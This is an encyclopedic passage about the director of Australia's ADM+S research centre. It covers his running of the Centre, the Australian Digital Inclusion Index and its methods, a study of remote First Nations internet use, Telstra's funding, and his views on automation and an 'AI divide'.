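ADM+S started in 2020, the year after the award. Thomas was using the title of director by April, according to ACOLA's biography. His work at the Social Change platform ended when the Centre began, and RMIT later appointed Lisa Given to direct the platform, as Campus Morning Mail's *Appointments* reports.

He probably became a Distinguished Professor, a rank above ordinary professor, between April 2020 and November 2023, after the Centre had won its funding. Internet Policy Review called him a professor while he ran the platform, as did Technology Decisions in October 2019 and ACOLA in April 2020. The Academy's page for its November 2023 event gives the higher title. However, RMIT's page about the Centre uses both titles for him, so he may already have held the higher rank when the earlier sources called him "Professor".

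## What has he done and argued as director of ADM+S?

### Running the Centre

Thomas told the Australian Research Council that a key part of his job is to help colleagues and students work across universities and disciplines. He manages the centre with Jean Burgess, the associate director. They co-chair the executive committee, which oversees research projects, staffing and budgets, and they both sign the yearly directors' report.

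According to the ADM+S Centre's *Annual Report 2025*, the Centre had 230 members, eight universities and 20 partner organisations. It started in 2020 with nine universities, so RMIT's reference to eight others was probably correct at the time. The 2025 list includes the University of Melbourne but not Western Sydney University.

The ADM+S Centre spent most of its first two years recruiting and setting up, during the COVID-19 pandemic. By 2023 its projects had produced some concrete results. The Centre says these include a report for the New South Wales Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The report identified over 270 automated systems in use in government there.

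OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three years after the Centre won its grant. ADM+S responded in 2024 with nine "Signature Projects", in which social and technical researchers work together on subjects such as generative AI, authenticity and sustainability. In the Centre's *2024 Annual Report released* (2025), Thomas said the projects were "setting a new agenda for the second half of the Centre's life".

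The Centre also secured A$14.4 million in new investment in 2024, about three times what the original ARC grant provides in an average year. It reported another A$3.5 million in 2025. The 2024 total included two unusually large projects, a national study of Indigenous digital inclusion and the Australian Internet Observatory, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the Centre was doing worse. Thomas leads the Observatory, a research facility, according to Peking University HSBC Business School's *Mapping Digital Inclusion in Australia* (2024).

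The Observatory will improve the Centre's tools for studying digital platforms and make them available to other researchers. ARC funding ends in 2027, and the Centre expects the Observatory to be a legacy of its work. In their 2025 report, Thomas and Burgess wrote that they were also focusing more on putting research into practice. For example, the Inclusive AI Capabilities Lab works with partner organisations on ways to use AI responsibly.

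Thomas was still director in 2026. He signed the annual report the Centre released in April, its website named him as director in August, and no news of a successor had appeared by early December. While director, he also published the book *Wi-Fi* (2021) with Ellie Rennie and Rowan Wilken.

### The Australian Digital Inclusion Index

The Index, which Thomas's team first published in 2016, gives Australia a score from 0 to 100 for digital inclusion. It also gives scores for regions and social groups. The total is the average of three equally weighted scores:

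- **Access** covers internet connections, devices and how often people go online.
- **Affordability** compares the cost of a good connection with household income.
- **Digital Ability** covers skills such as finding information, creating content and using a mobile phone.

An online survey would miss many of the people the Australian Digital Inclusion Index is most concerned with, so the team sends invitations by post and lets people answer on paper (see the Index's *How we collect the data*). For the 2025 edition, 3,065 people answered the general survey in 2024, and two related projects added 2,805 First Nations (Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander) respondents.

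Affordability is the hardest of the three to calculate. The researchers first define an adequate package for each household as unlimited home broadband and a phone plan with at least 61 gigabytes a month for everyone aged 13 or over. They estimate the package's price in the household's type of area, subtract it from the household's income and convert what is left into a score. The package costs from $161 a month for a person living alone to $1,227 for a household of 11 or more. Because the score is based on the price of this package and not on what people actually pay, a pensioner who spends $20 a month on a prepaid phone can still get a low score.

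In the 2025 edition of *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide*, Thomas, McCosker and colleagues reported national scores of 76.8 for Access, 70.3 for Affordability and 73.6 for Digital Ability. The three scores average 73.6.

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index counts people who score below 61 as digitally excluded, and those at 50 or below as highly excluded. According to its *About the Index*, anyone above 61 can make accessible, affordable and effective use of the internet. But the researchers originally set that line from the spread of scores in 2020, so it is more a convention than a tested minimum. They have also raised the "highly excluded" line from 45 to 50, so comparing the size of that group with earlier editions is misleading.

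| Group | Share digitally excluded, 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| All Australians | 20.6% |
| Aged 75 and over | 66.5% |
| Lowest-income households | 63% |
| Did not complete secondary school | 54.5% |
| Public housing residents | 45.2% |
| First Nations people | 40.9% |

These groups overlap, so the table can't show which disadvantage matters most. Many people over 75, for example, left school early and live on a pension.

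It is also hard to tell how much the country has improved. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Digital preparedness* (2025) gives a national score of 73.2 for 2022, probably from the Index's 2023 edition. The total has therefore hardly moved, even though Access rose by 4.8 points between the two editions and Digital Ability by 8.7. This is probably because the team changed its method for Affordability. The other scores imply that Affordability was about 82.7 in the earlier edition, against 70.3 now. Thomas and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two Affordability scores, and the same caution should apply to the totals.

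The team's advice to governments is mainly about cost. Most households with incomes below $41,000 a year would have to spend more than a tenth of their income on a good connection. The team recommends cheaper home broadband for these households, and wants governments to plan and fund broadband in public housing alongside electricity and water. It also wants banks and government agencies to keep face-to-face and telephone services until everyone can manage online.

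The Bureau of Statistics treats the Index as a national indicator of how prepared Australia is for digital change, and Australia's National AI Plan cites the Index's figures on digital exclusion (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Spread the benefits*).

### Mapping the Digital Gap

Thomas is the chief investigator of Mapping the Digital Gap, a project that has studied internet use among First Nations people in remote and very remote Australia since 2022. More than 150,000 First Nations people live in these areas, and national surveys reach few of them. Daniel Featherstone of RMIT is the first author of the project's 2025 report.

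Thomas told the ARC that he was "particularly proud" of the project, which he described as the first study of how First Nations communities in remote Australia use digital technologies. His Swinburne colleagues had already studied the subject on three outstations, so the project is better described as the first large study.

*Mapping the Digital Gap* (Featherstone, Ormond-Parker and colleagues, 2025) described the first phase, from 2022 to 2024. The team made 32 visits to 12 communities, including Kalumburu in the far north of Western Australia and Erub in the Torres Strait. They worked with local First Nations organisations and 44 community co-researchers, and collected 2,063 surveys and 350 interviews. Each community received a yearly report on its results, with a plan for improving digital inclusion there.

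| Survey respondents who | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the internet | 80% | 86% |
| Used it daily | 44% | 62% |
| Used social media to keep in touch with family and friends | 49% | 62% |
| Banked online in the last six months | 52% | 58% |
| Used online government services in the last six months | 43% | 52% |

Even after this growth, three in four First Nations people in remote and very remote communities were digitally excluded, according to the ADM+S Centre's *New report* (2025). The main problem was Access, where these communities scored 42.4 points below other Australians, compared with gaps of 19.3 points for Digital Ability and 11 for Affordability.

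Distance from the cities explains little of the gap. First Nations people in very remote areas scored 22.8 points below the national average for other Australians and 19.7 points below other Australians in very remote areas. Other Australians in very remote areas therefore scored only about three points below their own national average. But some of them live in mining towns with high incomes and good services, while the "very remote" category also includes small communities with a single public phone.

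The 2026 survey covered nine communities. The Queenslander's *Remote television failures driving up internet costs* (2026) reported that 98 per cent of people had internet access, up from 86 per cent two years earlier. The comparison is not exact, because the project moved to mostly new sites in 2025. Seven of the nine communities were also surveyed in 2025, so the growth in Starlink satellite internet use, from 4 per cent that year to 24 per cent in 2026, is a better guide to change.

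The same survey found that two-thirds of people had no working free-to-air television. Power surges damaged satellite equipment, and technicians were hard to get. People watched streaming services on their phones instead, which used up their data. Households spent an average of $345 a month on mobile and internet services, and 83 per cent of respondents said they were cutting back on essentials to pay for internet access. Featherstone added that people without television relied more on social media for news, and so saw more misinformation and racism.

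This is a less welcome form of the convergence that the broadcasting inquiry dealt with. People are moving from television to the internet because their television service has broken down, and the internet costs them more. The researchers are also waiting to see whether households can keep paying for Starlink, since outstation families had trouble with their satellite bills.

The project now also measures progress towards a goal Australian governments agreed on in 2021, that First Nations people should have equal levels of digital inclusion by 2026. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *Measuring Digital Inclusion for First Nations Australians* (2025) reports a national score of 63.4 for First Nations people and 73.9 for other Australians, a gap of 10.5 points. It is not yet possible to estimate a path to equality, according to the Productivity Commission's *Socio-economic outcome area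 17*. The next update of the Index is due in 2027, after the deadline.

### Telstra's money

Telstra has supported the Index since 2015. It also pays for much of Mapping the Digital Gap and has agreed to fund its second phase until 2028. The ARC contributes to both through ADM+S, and the federal government gave the Index team $6 million to collect more First Nations data.

Telstra contributes staff as well as funding. Two of its employees, Heather Rea and Lauren Ganley, wrote the 2025 Index with eight co-authors, and Ganley also co-wrote the 2025 Mapping the Digital Gap report. Telstra's chief executive wrote the foreword to the Index, and the company uses the results to decide where to direct its digital inclusion programmes.

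The publications disclose this. Thomas, Barraket and colleagues (2018) stated on the contents page of *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* that the report was "for Telstra" and that its opinions were their own. Featherstone and colleagues likewise wrote that their views were not necessarily those of Telstra, the ARC or the government, but one of them works for Telstra, which makes that statement harder to interpret.

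Telstra has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells internet services in remote communities and would gain customers if governments helped poorer households pay for broadband. But many of the results are awkward for a telephone company. The team reports that prepaid mobile data costs more per gigabyte than home broadband, that poor families go without essentials to stay connected, and that almost a fifth of Australians accept slower speeds or less data to save money. A separate organisation, the Social Research Centre, runs the general survey. There is no evidence here that Telstra has changed a finding, but its staff could have influenced which questions the team asked and what it recommended.

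Thomas has had ties to both the telecommunications industry and consumer advocates. He sat on Telstra's consumer roundtable, and the ADM+S Centre lists him as a board member of the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network, which represents phone and internet users.

### Who gains from automation?

Thomas (2023) set out his views on automation most fully in *Machine questions*, an essay in the magazine *Inside Story*. The essay is a review of *Power and Progress*, a history of technology by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, so much of the argument is theirs. They dispute the idea that better technology makes workers more productive and so raises everyone's wages.

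One of Acemoglu and Johnson's examples is medieval England. Between 1000 and 1300, better mills, ploughs and fertiliser roughly doubled yields per hectare, yet living standards for most people seem to have fallen. Landowners controlled the mills and could force labourers to work longer hours, and the church took most of the surplus and built cathedrals. A modern example is the supermarket self-checkout, which they call "so-so automation". It moves scanning from the cashier to the customer, so the shop employs fewer people but food gets no cheaper.

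They conclude that people can choose what kind of technology to develop, and that conflict over it can be productive. Thomas's example was the agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023. Under it, writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but a studio can't force them to, and it can't pay a writer less because a script began as an AI draft. Thomas, who had written a history of copyright, noted that the studios may have gained as well. Copyright may not protect a script written by a machine, so studios have a reason to keep human writers.

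He then added his own argument that decisions made or informed by machines may bypass laws and procedures written for older ways of deciding. He cited as evidence robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used averaged income records to demand repayment of welfare benefits.

Suppose a man earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and correctly claims benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads his wages over the whole year, as if he had earned $1,000 every fortnight. This makes it look as if he was working while on benefits, so the system sends him a debt notice, although he owes nothing.

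Thomas called robodebt "a very simple automated system" and argued that if institutions failed to control it, they will face greater risks from more complex ones unless they adapt. His argument is persuasive but not certain, because a more sophisticated system might have avoided robodebt's crude mistake. However, its own mistakes would probably be harder for an official or a claimant to find.

Thomas also disagreed with Acemoglu and Johnson about AI. He thought their description of an "AI illusion" was premature because they had largely finished the book before the latest versions of ChatGPT came out. He wanted readers to consider the "surprising capabilities" of large language models, the technology behind such chatbots. Progress since 2023 has proved him right about the capabilities, though it does not show who will benefit from them.

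Six weeks after the essay, on 16 and 17 November 2023, he co-convened the annual symposium of the Australian Academy of the Humanities, "Between humans & machines: exploring the pasts and futures of automation", which covered both the possibilities and the hazards of automation. Neither "Machine questions" nor his later article on the "AI divide" nor the 2025 directors' report discusses catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

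### An Australian "AI divide"

Thomas could use the Index to test part of this argument about who benefits. In 2024 his team asked Australians for the first time whether they had recently used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or computer code). Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues, including Thomas, published the results in *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* (2025).

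They found that 45.6 per cent had used AI, including 69.1 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 but only 15.5 per cent of those aged 65 to 74. Professionals were much more likely to have used it than labourers (67.9 per cent compared with 31.8 per cent). The Index report gives figures of 36.6 per cent for First Nations people and 33.9 per cent for people with disability. All these figures date from 2024, so current use is almost certainly higher.

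Hegarty and colleagues argue that this divide could deepen existing inequalities. People with weak digital skills may miss the benefits of AI at work and in education, and may also be easier to deceive with deepfakes and AI-written scams. If they avoid the technology out of fear, they fall further behind. Thomas made the same case in the Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *Digital divide narrows but gaps remain for Australians as GenAI use surges*, saying that AI could bring "significant benefits for everyone" but would do most good if nobody was left behind.

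Cost may be another barrier, but the publications give different figures for how many people pay for AI. The Index report says 13.7 per cent of Australians, while the article says 13.6 per cent of AI users, which would be about 6 per cent of Australians. The article is probably right, since the researchers would have had little reason to ask non-users about subscriptions.

Not every result fits the pattern of older inequalities. In the Index report, 58.8 per cent of people who speak a language other than English at home used AI, compared with 41.4 per cent of those who speak only English, perhaps because the tools translate well. The survey also measured whether people used AI, not whether they benefited from it. A student who lets a chatbot write an essay counts as a user but may learn less than one who writes it unaided.

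In October 2026 ADM+S published the views of a community panel of 25 people aged 19 to 68. *Knowing when and when not to use AI* (Nickels, 2026) reported that the panel found AI increasingly difficult to avoid. The members thought being able to question AI and decide when to use it mattered more than knowing how it works. The panel was too small to represent the country, but its views point to a problem with the survey, which counts people who understand AI and choose not to use it the same as people who don't know how.
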